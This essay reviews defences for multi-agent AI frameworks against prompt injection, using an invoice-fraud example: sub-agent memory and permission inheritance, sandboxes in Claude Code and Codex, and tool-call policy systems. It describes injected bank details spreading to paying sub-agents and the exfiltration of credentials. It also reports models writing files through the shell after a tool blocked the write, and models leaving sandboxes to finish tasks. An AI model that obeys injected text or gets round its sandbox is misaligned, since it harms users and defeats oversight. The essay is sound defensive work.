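Much of the research on prompt injection is about whether an attacker can take over a single agent. Cai and colleagues assume the attacker has already done so and ask how far the damage spreads.

They model the system as a tree with the main agent at the root, and every sub-agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, such as reading or paying, and a set of permissions over other agents. A sub-agent inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. It can be session-based, holding a continuing conversation with a user or its parent, or task-oriented, doing one job and returning the result.

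A correct framework must then preserve three invariants. The one for memory depends on the inheritance setting. If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) is the sub-agent's, then:

- full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ the part of m(a) that the parent selected
- no inheritance: m(b) = ∅

The invariant for resources uses a table, τ, that lists the tools and services each role may use:

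Access(b) ⊆ τ(role of b)

The termination invariant allows an agent to stop another only if it has permission to stop agents and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent.

These invariants check only whether a framework follows its own settings, so somebody still has to choose good ones. A framework set to copy everything satisfies the memory invariant, and a role table that gives the reading role a payment tool satisfies the resource invariant.

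Cai and colleagues examined OpenClaw and two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, and found four kinds of weakness.

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents inherit too much memory | Yes, the parent's whole context | Limited, because the parent selects what to pass on |
| No enforced link between role and tools | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
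| Running sub-agents keep outdated memory | Yes | Yes |
| A sub-agent can stop another with the same parent | Yes | No, because neither has session-based sub-agents |

These weaknesses make one another worse. Suppose the reading sub-agent's summary puts the false bank details in the orchestrator's memory. In a framework that copies everything, each paying sub-agent started afterwards receives them too. OpenClaw withheld only four tools from sub-agents, all for managing sessions, so a misled sub-agent could do a great deal. If the employee corrects the orchestrator, the sub-agents already at work never get the correction. One of them could also stop the sub-agent checking payments.

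Cai and colleagues demonstrated every weakness on OpenClaw, using mostly default settings but with command-line access switched on. They reproduced the results with models from five more vendors and concluded that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they report successes without success rates, and a more careful model might follow inherited instructions less often. But changing the model cannot prevent OpenClaw from copying the memory, which happens before the sub-agent's model reads anything.

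Hermes and Agent Zero did better mainly because they have fewer features. Hermes also prompts the user to confirm some critical commands, which it detects by keyword. Cai and colleagues describe inheritance in both as "narrow by convention rather than by enforced policy", so a later version could widen it without breaking any framework rule.

### A registry, filtered memory and a log of withdrawals

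Cai and colleagues propose using a central registry to limit which tools an agent can use and which agents it can stop. When a parent starts a sub-agent, the registry records which tools the sub-agent's role allows and what the sub-agent may do to other agents. The parent cannot grant permissions it lacks, so attenuation holds, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. When the sub-agent tries to use a tool, or to start or stop an agent, an enforcement point looks up its entry and refuses anything not listed there. Permission to stop an agent names that agent, and only the agent's parent can have it. A sub-agent that makes payments could therefore never get permission to stop the agent that checks it.

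Because the entry is fixed, nothing the sub-agent reads later can widen its permissions. But if the task turns out to need another tool, the parent has to start a new sub-agent. MCP's authorization procedure, by contrast, lets a client's permissions grow during a task.

The framework would divide the parent agent's memory into segments and label each by sensitivity, such as public, limited to the task, or privileged. A new sub-agent would receive only the segments its role is cleared to read. A sub-agent that makes a payment might get the supplier's name and the amount due, but not the employee's other messages.

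Cai and colleagues leave accurate labelling of segments to future work. Labels based on sensitivity also seem poorly suited to preventing prompt injection. An invoice may contain nothing confidential, so the framework could reasonably label it public, and then every sub-agent would be cleared to read the injected line. To stop this, a label would have to record who wrote the text as well as who may read it. Authorship would be difficult to record for a summary, which can mix the company's own records with a stranger's words in one sentence.

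For outdated memory, the parent and its running sub-agents would share a log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An entry records that someone has updated or withdrawn a segment, and when. Before acting on an item it received at time t₀, a sub-agent checks the log:

the item is valid ⇔ the log contains no withdrawal of its segment after t₀

If the finance department withdraws a supplier's approval at ten, a payment sub-agent that started at nine will find the withdrawal when it checks the approval before paying. But a model might skip the check or ignore the result, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself makes the check before it commits an action.

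The stronger version still has to determine which items an action depends on, and a model's output does not list them. Withdrawn text also stays in the sub-agent's context and can still influence the model. Someone also has to notice that the information is bad before anyone can withdraw it. Cai and colleagues explain how their defences would block the attacks they demonstrated, but they report no measurements of the defences.

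### Grants that narrow down the tree in L3M

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) present a working framework from Amazon that enforces such limits. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so they could prove properties of the code that runs.

In L3M, a parent asks for a sub-agent with a particular grant. The framework reads the parent's grant from a ledger and starts the sub-agent only if the requested grant lies within the parent's. It never trims a wider request to fit. L3M's grants cover resources such as files, network addresses and messages, but the same rule can be applied to payments. If the orchestrator, with its limit of €5,000 per invoice, asked for a sub-agent with a limit of €6,000, it would get no sub-agent. Trimming the request to €5,000 would also be safe, but it would hide that the orchestrator had asked for too much.

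The framework then creates a token for each permission in the sub-agent's grant. A tool cannot act without the right token, and the framework never offers the model a tool that its tokens do not cover. The right to start sub-agents is also a permission, and it has three levels. An agent may start no sub-agents, only ones that end when the call that started them returns, or lasting ones. Sub-agents of the same parent cannot message each other unless a grant allows it.

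L3M also lets agents write new tools for themselves. This could undermine any limit set when an agent is created, so each new tool has to declare the kinds of access it needs, and it runs with the tokens already held by the agent that wrote it.

Limits at creation also let a program use a sub-agent to shield other agents from untrusted content. In one pattern that Eisenach and colleagues describe, a program gives an untrusted web page to a new sub-agent with an empty grant and asks it a single question. The program reduces the reply to yes, no or unclear, and passes only that word to the agent that will act. For an invoice, the question could be whether the document asks for a change of bank details. Injected text may still take over the sub-agent, but the sub-agent has no permissions to misuse. The three possible answers limit what an attacker can pass on to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6,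 bits of information, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Lending a budget and retiring a sub-agent

In L3M, a parent agent lends part of its budget to a sub-agent. As in *AESP*, the framework deducts the sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and rejects any limit larger than that budget.

L3M counts model calls, but the arithmetic is the same for money. Suppose the orchestrator has €20,000 for the day and lends €5,000 to each of four paying sub-agents:

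€20,000 − 4 × €5,000 = €0

The orchestrator has nothing left to lend, so the framework rejects a fifth loan of any size. This rule would also have prevented the earlier case in which three sub-agents each had a limit of €20,000, because the second loan would have failed.

When a sub-agent retires, its loan goes back to the parent, and a fifth loan can then succeed. If the loan is money, the sub-agent should return only what it hasn't spent, so one that has paid out €4,800 of its €5,000 should return €200. If the framework credited the parent with the full €5,000, the orchestrator could lend the same €4,800 twice, and the day's payments could exceed €20,000. Lending can also tie up unused money. Four sub-agents that each have one €300 invoice to pay would together hold the whole €20,000, and a fifth would have to wait even though €18,800 was going unspent.

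Retiring an agent in L3M also retires every agent below it, starting with the deepest. The framework deletes each agent's working directory and grant, so nothing can run as that agent again, but it keeps the log of what the agent did. If the company retired an orchestrator that had accepted a false instruction, none of its sub-agents could continue to act on that instruction, though this would not reverse payments already made. The termination rule in *When Child Inherits* specifies who may stop an agent but does not require the agent's sub-agents to stop with it, so a sub-agent could keep running after its parent had ended.

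### What L3M proves and what it assumes

| Subject | What Lean has checked | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grant at creation | A sub-agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent issues a grant to itself | Whether a person chose the first grant well |
| Grants across the tree | Every grant lies within the root agent's grant, plus certain rights belonging to the agents in between | Grants that a person issues later |
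| Budget | One batch of loans stays within the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| Tokens | The framework creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | Forgery, which checks in the build process prevent |
| Tools that agents write | Each program directly names only approved building blocks | Whether malicious code could cause harm while Lean loads it |

A sub-agent properly receives access to its parent's own code branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Even one level below the root, an agent's grant can therefore extend beyond the root agent's grant. Eisenach and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim that every grant in the tree lies within the root's, and proved a corrected statement that allows for these extra rights.

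Even the corrected statement is weaker than Tallam's rule, which limits the last agent in a chain to what every party before it could have done. In L3M, a grandparent can issue a grant directly to its grandchild, and the framework checks that grant against the grandparent's permissions but not the parent's.

Eisenach and colleagues' proofs also depend on software that they have not proved correct, including Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and six small files of C code. The proofs establish properties of individual checks, but none covers a whole session. An attacker who takes over an agent can still do anything the agent's grant allows.

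Tight limits also reduce how much work agents get done. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts per task. When the agent could run shell commands without review, it solved 41.7% of the tasks. With only tools whose effects were reversible or bounded in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% using the same model and no permission checks, though nobody had yet tuned L3M for performance. The experiment measured how much performance drops without the shell, but not how much it drops when a team of agents works with narrower grants or lent budgets.

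### What Claude Code and Codex pass on

The documentation for Claude Code and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how far major products follow these rules. It is weaker evidence than a test because it describes how the makers intend the products to behave.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts without the parent's conversation in its context. It receives its own instructions, a task description written by the parent's model and usually the project's standing instructions. Injected text in the parent's conversation can therefore reach the sub-agent only if the parent's model repeats it in the task description or the sub-agent encounters it independently.

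The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that copies the whole conversation and all of the parent's tools. In recent versions, the model can start forks on its own unless the user switches this off. A fork costs less than a new sub-agent that needs the same background, because it reuses text the model has already processed. But forks bring back the full copying that Cai and colleagues criticised in OpenClaw, which supports their concern that new features can widen inheritance.

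By default, a sub-agent in Claude Code gets the main conversation's tools, except for a few that the framework removes. The framework removes more from sub-agents that run in the background, as most do, but these can still run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and use every MCP tool. If the main conversation had access to the payment server, the reading sub-agent would too, unless its definition file blocked that access.

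A sub-agent can have more access than its parent. Its definition file can connect it to an MCP server that the main conversation does not have, or let it edit files without asking when the main conversation has to ask. Both break the rule of attenuation, but there is a case for the first. Under strict attenuation, the orchestrator needs every permission that any of its sub-agents will use, so it becomes the most valuable agent to attack. If only the payment sub-agent has the payment tool, an attacker who injects text into the orchestrator cannot use the tool directly. The attacker can still get the orchestrator to request a payment, so the confused deputy problem remains. The authority in this design comes from whoever wrote the definition file. If the file belongs to a project, Claude Code connects to servers defined in it only after the user has marked the project's folder as trusted.

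Both products let the parent's looser approval settings override a sub-agent's stricter ones. If the main conversation in Claude Code skips permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, whatever their definition files say. Sub-agents in Codex inherit the parent's sandbox policy. OpenAI says Codex also reapplies the user's choices from the session, even if the sub-agent's file sets a different default. A user who turns off approvals for the main agent may therefore also turn them off for a sub-agent that was meant to be more restricted. In runs where nobody can answer a prompt, Codex has the safe default of failing any action that needs new approval.

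The products also limit how many sub-agents can exist. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 sub-agents at once, with no limit on the total over a session. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex documentation, gave defaults of one layer and six open threads. The current edition still lists a setting for the number of threads but no longer lists one for depth.

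Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can also cap the total model spending for a request. All the sub-agents share this budget, whereas L3M gives each its own loan. A shared budget leaves no money idle, but one runaway sub-agent can use up what the others need. In the SDK's documentation, Anthropic advises developers to set these limits even if they have told the model to delegate less, because the framework enforces limits, whereas instructions only steer the model.

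Stopping a sub-agent is less final in Claude Code than in L3M. If the model stopped the sub-agent, the model can later resume it by sending it a message. The sub-agent then resumes with its full history, including anything that misled it. If the user stopped the sub-agent, Claude Code refuses such messages until the user resumes it.

### Tampering and misconfiguration

The main objection is that a framework is ordinary software running beside the model and its tools. It falls well short of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor because it is usually large and changes often. An agent that can run commands may also be able to edit the files that set its limits. Even in L3M, the broadest permission, "wild", includes an unrestricted shell. An agent with that permission could change its own grant with one command, and the only safeguard is a review step.

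A framework is also easy to misconfigure. Claude Code ignores any field name it does not recognise in a definition file and reports this only in a debug log. A sub-agent whose file has no list of tools receives every tool available to sub-agents. Someone who misspells the name of the tools field could therefore give the reading sub-agent all of those tools while believing they had restricted it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the same mistake would leave it with no tools.

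Supporters of framework limits can answer that an organisation can set outer limits for everyone. In Claude Code, restrictions that an administrator sets apply to every sub-agent, regardless of its definition file. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for the company's own use of Codex, where a separate requirements file permits only a read-only sandbox mode and one that also allows writing in the workspace. A mistake in a sub-agent's file can still give the sub-agent more access than its task needs, but not more than the organisation allows.

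To protect a limit from tampering, the framework can choose it and leave a lower layer to enforce it. For example, Codex's sandbox also covers the programs an agent starts, and OpenAI enforces it with each operating system's own mechanisms. The operating system could not choose the limits itself, but once the framework has started each process with the right restrictions, the operating system can maintain them even if an attacker takes over the agent.

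This division of labour suits files, programs and network addresses, but an operating system cannot enforce a €5,000 limit on payments. L3M can count model calls because they all pass through the framework. A framework can count payments the same way only if they must all go through its payment tool. If a sub-agent can run commands and find a banking password, it can make payments that the framework doesn't count.

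A framework also cannot limit agents it did not start. The outside firm that checks suppliers runs its agent in its own framework. That agent shares no parent with the company's sub-agents, so the orchestrator's grant and budget do not apply to it.

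## The case for confining agents with the operating system

People who favour operating-system confinement assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, so they try to limit what its process can reach when that happens. They have the operating system enforce this limit, where the agent cannot change it, because a framework can contain bugs and an agent with a shell may be able to tamper with the framework.

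Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports failures in both the model and Claude Code. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine. The prompt included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences around the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the request. Only a limit on the files Claude could read, or on the addresses it could contact, would have stopped it. Three of the Claude Code vulnerabilities reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

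Better models reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't eliminate it. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. An attacker can make that many attempts by, for example, sending 100 invoices to a company that uses an agent to process them.

### How an operating system separates programs

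Suppose the reading sub-agent runs a program to convert an invoice from PDF to text, and the program turns out to be malicious. The program runs as a process, which has its own memory and normally cannot access the memory of other processes. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the process's permissions, and nothing the model writes can bypass that check. The kernel is therefore the closest thing to a reference monitor that most computers already have, although most kernels are far too large to test completely.

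The kernel grants or refuses access based on the user account a program runs under. Agents usually run under the account of the person who started them, so the kernel would let the conversion program read the finance employee's private documents. If the agent had its own account, the kernel would refuse. Separate accounts also protect processes from one another. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found that processes running under the same account could read one another's environment variables, which often hold passwords or keys.

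A sandbox narrows the permissions of particular processes within an account. macOS has a sandbox mechanism called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the computer, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. If a sandbox let the conversion program write to only one folder and blocked its network access, the program could still falsify the text of the invoices in that folder, but it could not change files elsewhere or send anything out.

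Containers use similar Linux features to build an environment with its own files, list of processes and network settings, and often caps on memory and processor time. Inside one, the conversion program would not find the employee's documents at all. However, ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor separates the machine from the host. A program that took over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to get through the hypervisor to reach the host.

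This extra strength has practical drawbacks. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. When the machine failed to start, the agent could not help the user find out why, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also shut out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring.

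### Two comparisons of agents with operating systems

An agent that manages files, programs and connections for others has some of the duties of an operating system. Two papers from 2026 examine whether such agents also have an operating system's protections, using different analogies.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, from May, compares an agent to an operating system and treats the model as an untrusted user. The framework is the kernel, tools are system calls, and the model's context is memory. Skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend an agent, are programs. A kernel has to stay secure whatever its users do, so by analogy a framework has to stay secure even if an attacker fully controls the model's output.

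The researchers examined four open-source agents, each the most popular of its type on GitHub. OpenClaw is designed for broad functionality, IronClaw for security, and Nanobot for a small code base. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. The researchers checked the agents for nine protections used in operating systems, then tried 16 attacks, mostly with recommended settings. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in up to three trials. Monitoring programs in the Linux kernel recorded what each agent did, so the results do not rely on the agents' own reports. The table shows the number of successful attacks.

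| Protection under test | Attacks tried | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface to tools | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox around code, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protected logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

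Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so their totals make them look slightly better than they are.

The sandbox row is good evidence for confinement. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five attacks worked. The other three agents stopped 13 of 15 between them, and small mistakes in the sandboxes explain the two that succeeded. (Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and the researchers turned it on because the project recommends it.)

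The other rows show weaknesses inside the sandbox. In all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent message people it had no reason to contact. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, and none isolated one tool's results from the next tool call. Likewise, a container around the company's whole payment system would not stop an injected line from passing through the reading sub-agent's summary to the paying sub-agent.

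The paper concludes that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. This holds for IronClaw, where 6 of the 7 successful attacks also worked with GPT-5.5. On OpenClaw, however, all 16 attacks worked with the open-weight model Qwen, but only 5 worked with GPT-5.5. A determined attacker would probably do better than 5, since the researchers had not adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, but an unconfined agent still depends heavily on its model's refusals.

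Li and colleagues, writing in October, treat the model as the processor and the software around it as the operating system. They started from 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, rather than from the parts of an agent, and looked for the counterpart of each in product documentation, source code and research papers. To decide whether a protection worked, they mainly checked whether it met Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

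| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Present, but the model can disregard the safeguard or get round it by an unchecked route | 26 |
| Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

The missing mechanisms include separate privilege levels, resource limits, transactions that can undo half-finished work, and an audit trail the agent cannot rewrite. Of the 11 mechanisms that work, only four are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

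Ring 0 in the paper's title is the processor's most privileged mode, in which the kernel runs. The title is a metaphor for the authority agents have: by default, everything the model outputs carries the user's full authority, whether the model is following the employee's request or instructions in a stranger's invoice. Agents do not run in Ring 0, and the kernel still checks their system calls.

The count of 65 gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege separation, so it does not measure danger. The verdicts on 84 mechanisms rest on analysis alone. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and only two verdicts changed, both from missing to partly present. That gives some confidence in the rest, although they chose the 25 themselves rather than sampling at random.

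One experiment gives a clear reason for putting the limit in the kernel. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in a mode that skips approvals. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell without any attack prompting it, four times after the file tool had blocked the write. The shell lacked the file tool's check. A kernel applies the same rule to both tools because both have to make a system call to write a file.

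The papers disagree about where more work is needed. The May paper excludes coding agents because it regards their environments as more tightly controlled, but Li and colleagues found many gaps in them. The May paper also counts the model's context as memory and recommends a separate, limited context for each tool call. Li and colleagues leave the context out of their map and prioritize transactions and trustworthy logs. The May paper recommends adopting sandboxes now, while Li and colleagues object that a sandbox around the whole agent adds no protection inside it.

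The May paper's own results show that both are right about sandboxes. A single sandbox protects the computer from the agents. To also protect the sub-agent that makes payments from the one that reads, the company has to run them as separate processes with different permissions and control the text that passes between them.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe the defaults of the two coding agents as they stood in May and June 2026.

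| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | Only if the user turns it on | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder | The working folder and temporary folders, except Codex's settings and the project's version history |
| What can commands read? | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| What can commands reach on the network? | Approved domains, with a prompt for each new one | Nothing |

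The network limit is essential because agents have broad read access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without it, a misled agent could send out any secret it can read. Without limits on files, the agent could change parts of the system and regain network access. Codex users can also block the agent from reading chosen files. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, calls giving an agent a shell with internet access "fraught with risk" and links to a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI.

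Codex's cloud version runs in containers and works in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. Before the agent starts work, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off network access. The agent therefore cannot leak those secrets, even if someone misleads it completely.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not its built-in file tools, which rely on the framework's permission rules. Gemini CLI had the reverse arrangement, where the file tool had the check and the shell did not. Two defaults also weaken Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask the user to approve running it again outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. Until they do, whether a command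 is confined still depends partly on the framework and on a user who may be tired, and confinement was meant to avoid that dependence.

Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84% in internal use. An employee who would have had 200 prompts a day would have 32, and might read those properly. The published figures measure interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Anthropic's documentation describes the loss of speed only as "minimal".

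### What a sub-agent's process inherits

In both products, any program that a sandboxed command starts, directly or indirectly, stays inside the same sandbox. The kernel therefore applies attenuation to processes without the model's help, but it only prevents their permissions from growing and does not reduce them. Li and colleagues tested whether sub-agents could write outside the project folder in three permission modes of each of the three coding agents. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could do so exactly when its parent could. If the orchestrator's commands can reach the payment server, the reading sub-agent's commands can too, unless the framework starts them with tighter limits. Sub-agents that share a process also share the permissions the kernel gives it.

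Process limits do have an advantage when a framework loses track of a process it started. In the same tests, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the task's process was still running. A framework cannot control a process it no longer tracks, but the kernel keeps applying the sandbox's restrictions until the process ends.

### Building the boundary on Windows

Windows had no ready-made mechanism that suited Codex, so OpenAI had to build one. Until then, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the built-in options did not work. AppContainer, Windows' sandbox for apps, suits only programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may need almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut Codex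 off from the user's real files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows lacks it. Lowering the trust level of the project folder would have opened the folder to every other low-trust program on the computer.

OpenAI's first version gave the sandbox an identity of its own. Windows then required two permissions for every write:

write allowed ⇔ the user may write there and the sandbox identity may write there

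This is the intersection rule from Tallam's delegation chains, applied to files. The network limit was much weaker. Codex changed settings that common tools read before they connect, so that their connections failed. Programs that ignore those settings, including some legitimate ones, could still connect. Windows Firewall can block connections reliably, but OpenAI could not apply a firewall rule to only the restricted processes while they ran under the user's own account.

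The current version therefore runs commands under one of two extra accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. The setup needs administrator rights, which OpenAI had tried to avoid. Both versions had the same policy of no network access by default, but programs could ignore it in the first version. This is a small example of why people want the operating system to enforce the limit.

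Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a standard Windows account for agents, separate from the user's, and a contained workspace with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), both are off by default and only an administrator can turn them on. In the December 2025 preview, an agent can request access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. The user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, but the choice covers all six folders, so an agent that needs one invoice from Documents also gets access to the employee's pictures.

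Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a more general toolkit, Microsoft Execution Containers, as an early preview in June. Developers can use it to confine a single process or to give an agent a separate session under its own account. Windows attributes everything in that session to the agent's identity, which would make it easier to tell the payment agent's actions from the employee's in an audit trail. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, and cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

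Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources see the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. A sandbox that holds today's agents may therefore need a stronger boundary later. Established components seem the better choice for that boundary, because Anthropic's hypervisors, container software and system-call filters have proved dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

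### A permitted payment that is wrong

Stronger isolation would not have prevented the proxy's failure. Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account on that service. Claude had permission to read every file involved and to contact that address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there. It now checks whose credentials each request carries, so the fix depends on the contents of the traffic as well as its destination.

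The payment example has the same difficulty. Suppose the paying sub-agent runs in the tightest sandbox that still lets it work: it has its own account, can read only its task, and can connect only to the payment server. The task contains the false bank details, and the sub-agent orders a transfer of €4,800 to the fraudster. The kernel checks whether the process may read the task file and connect to the payment server, and it allows both. A correct payment of the same amount would make the same system calls and differ only in the account number, which is inside an encrypted request. Even if the kernel could read the number, it would have no supplier records to compare it with and no record of what the finance employee asked for.

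A tighter sandbox would not help, because blocking the payment server would also stop correct payments. Asking the employee to approve each connection would not help either, because the employee would be deciding whether the paying sub-agent may contact the payment server, and the right answer is yes.

The operating system can close the other routes to the bank. The company can run its payment program under a separate user account, the only one that can read the bank credential and connect to the bank. As long as the sandbox holds, a sub-agent with a shell then cannot bypass the program to make a payment, even by writing its own code. This fills the gap in a framework's spending count, which misses any payment made outside the framework's own tool. The payment program still has to compare the bank account number with the supplier's record.

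## The case for rules in the program that carries out the model's decisions

People who favour rules in the program want ordinary code to check the values in each tool call before carrying it out. For a payment, the code can compare the account number with the supplier register and add the amount to the day's total. If it tracks where each value came from, it can also check whether the account number came from the register or the invoice.

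A sandbox cannot make that last check, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents checks on the origin of data as a complement to sandboxing.

Some designs check each tool call against a policy. Others track the origin of every value so that untrusted text cannot control what the agents do next. Both work only if every tool call goes through the checking program.

### A policy on each tool call

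*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such policies. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but a new colleague might have the same name. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm.

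A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model re-examine its plan. The last option protects least against an attacker, because it leaves the decision to a model that the attacker may already have misled. For the invoices, the company could write a rule that runs before every payment, compares the account number with the one in the supplier register and stops the agent if they differ.

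Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that controls a robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. They also gave risky instructions to a coding agent. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, but the researchers judged 58 of those harmless, so about one alarm in six would have interrupted someone needlessly. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, while runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds.

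The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express the right rules, but not that a company would think of them in advance. Having a model write the rules helps only partly. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code, but some of them recognised only the sensitive files that o1 had seen in its examples. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

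### A new policy for each task

A policy that allows everything a finance department might need also allows many actions an attacker could exploit. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a model write a separate policy for each task, based on the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. Ordinary code then checks each call, applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

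Often the agent learns only during the work what it needs, so the model can propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. This applies the same rule of attenuation over time instead of from parent to sub-agent.

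Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. With a single policy covering a team of one coordinator and six specialised agents, Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

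Shi and colleagues obtained those main results in a setting that approves every expansion automatically, which they chose as a worst case. The solver's guarantee therefore did not apply, and the results depended on how well the model wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read.

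The model can also narrow a policy to the wrong calls. Suppose the employee's request names no accounts, so the initial policy allows payments of up to €5,000 to any account. The model then reads the invoice and proposes to allow only the account printed on it. The solver accepts this automatically because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one. The agent may now pay only the fraudster's account. To prevent this, the company needs a permanent rule that forbids payments to accounts outside the register. Progent supports such rules and gives them priority over the model's policy. But somebody has to write them correctly, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) counts this reliance on hand-written policies among Progent's main limitations.

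### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, take a different approach. Their system, CaMeL, never shows untrusted text to the model that decides what to do. It builds on a proposal that Willison made in 2023 to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the procedure, which would work like this for the invoices:

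1. The planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts the supplier and amount from each, looks up the supplier's account and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It keeps the text of each invoice in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the supplier's name and the amount.
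4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

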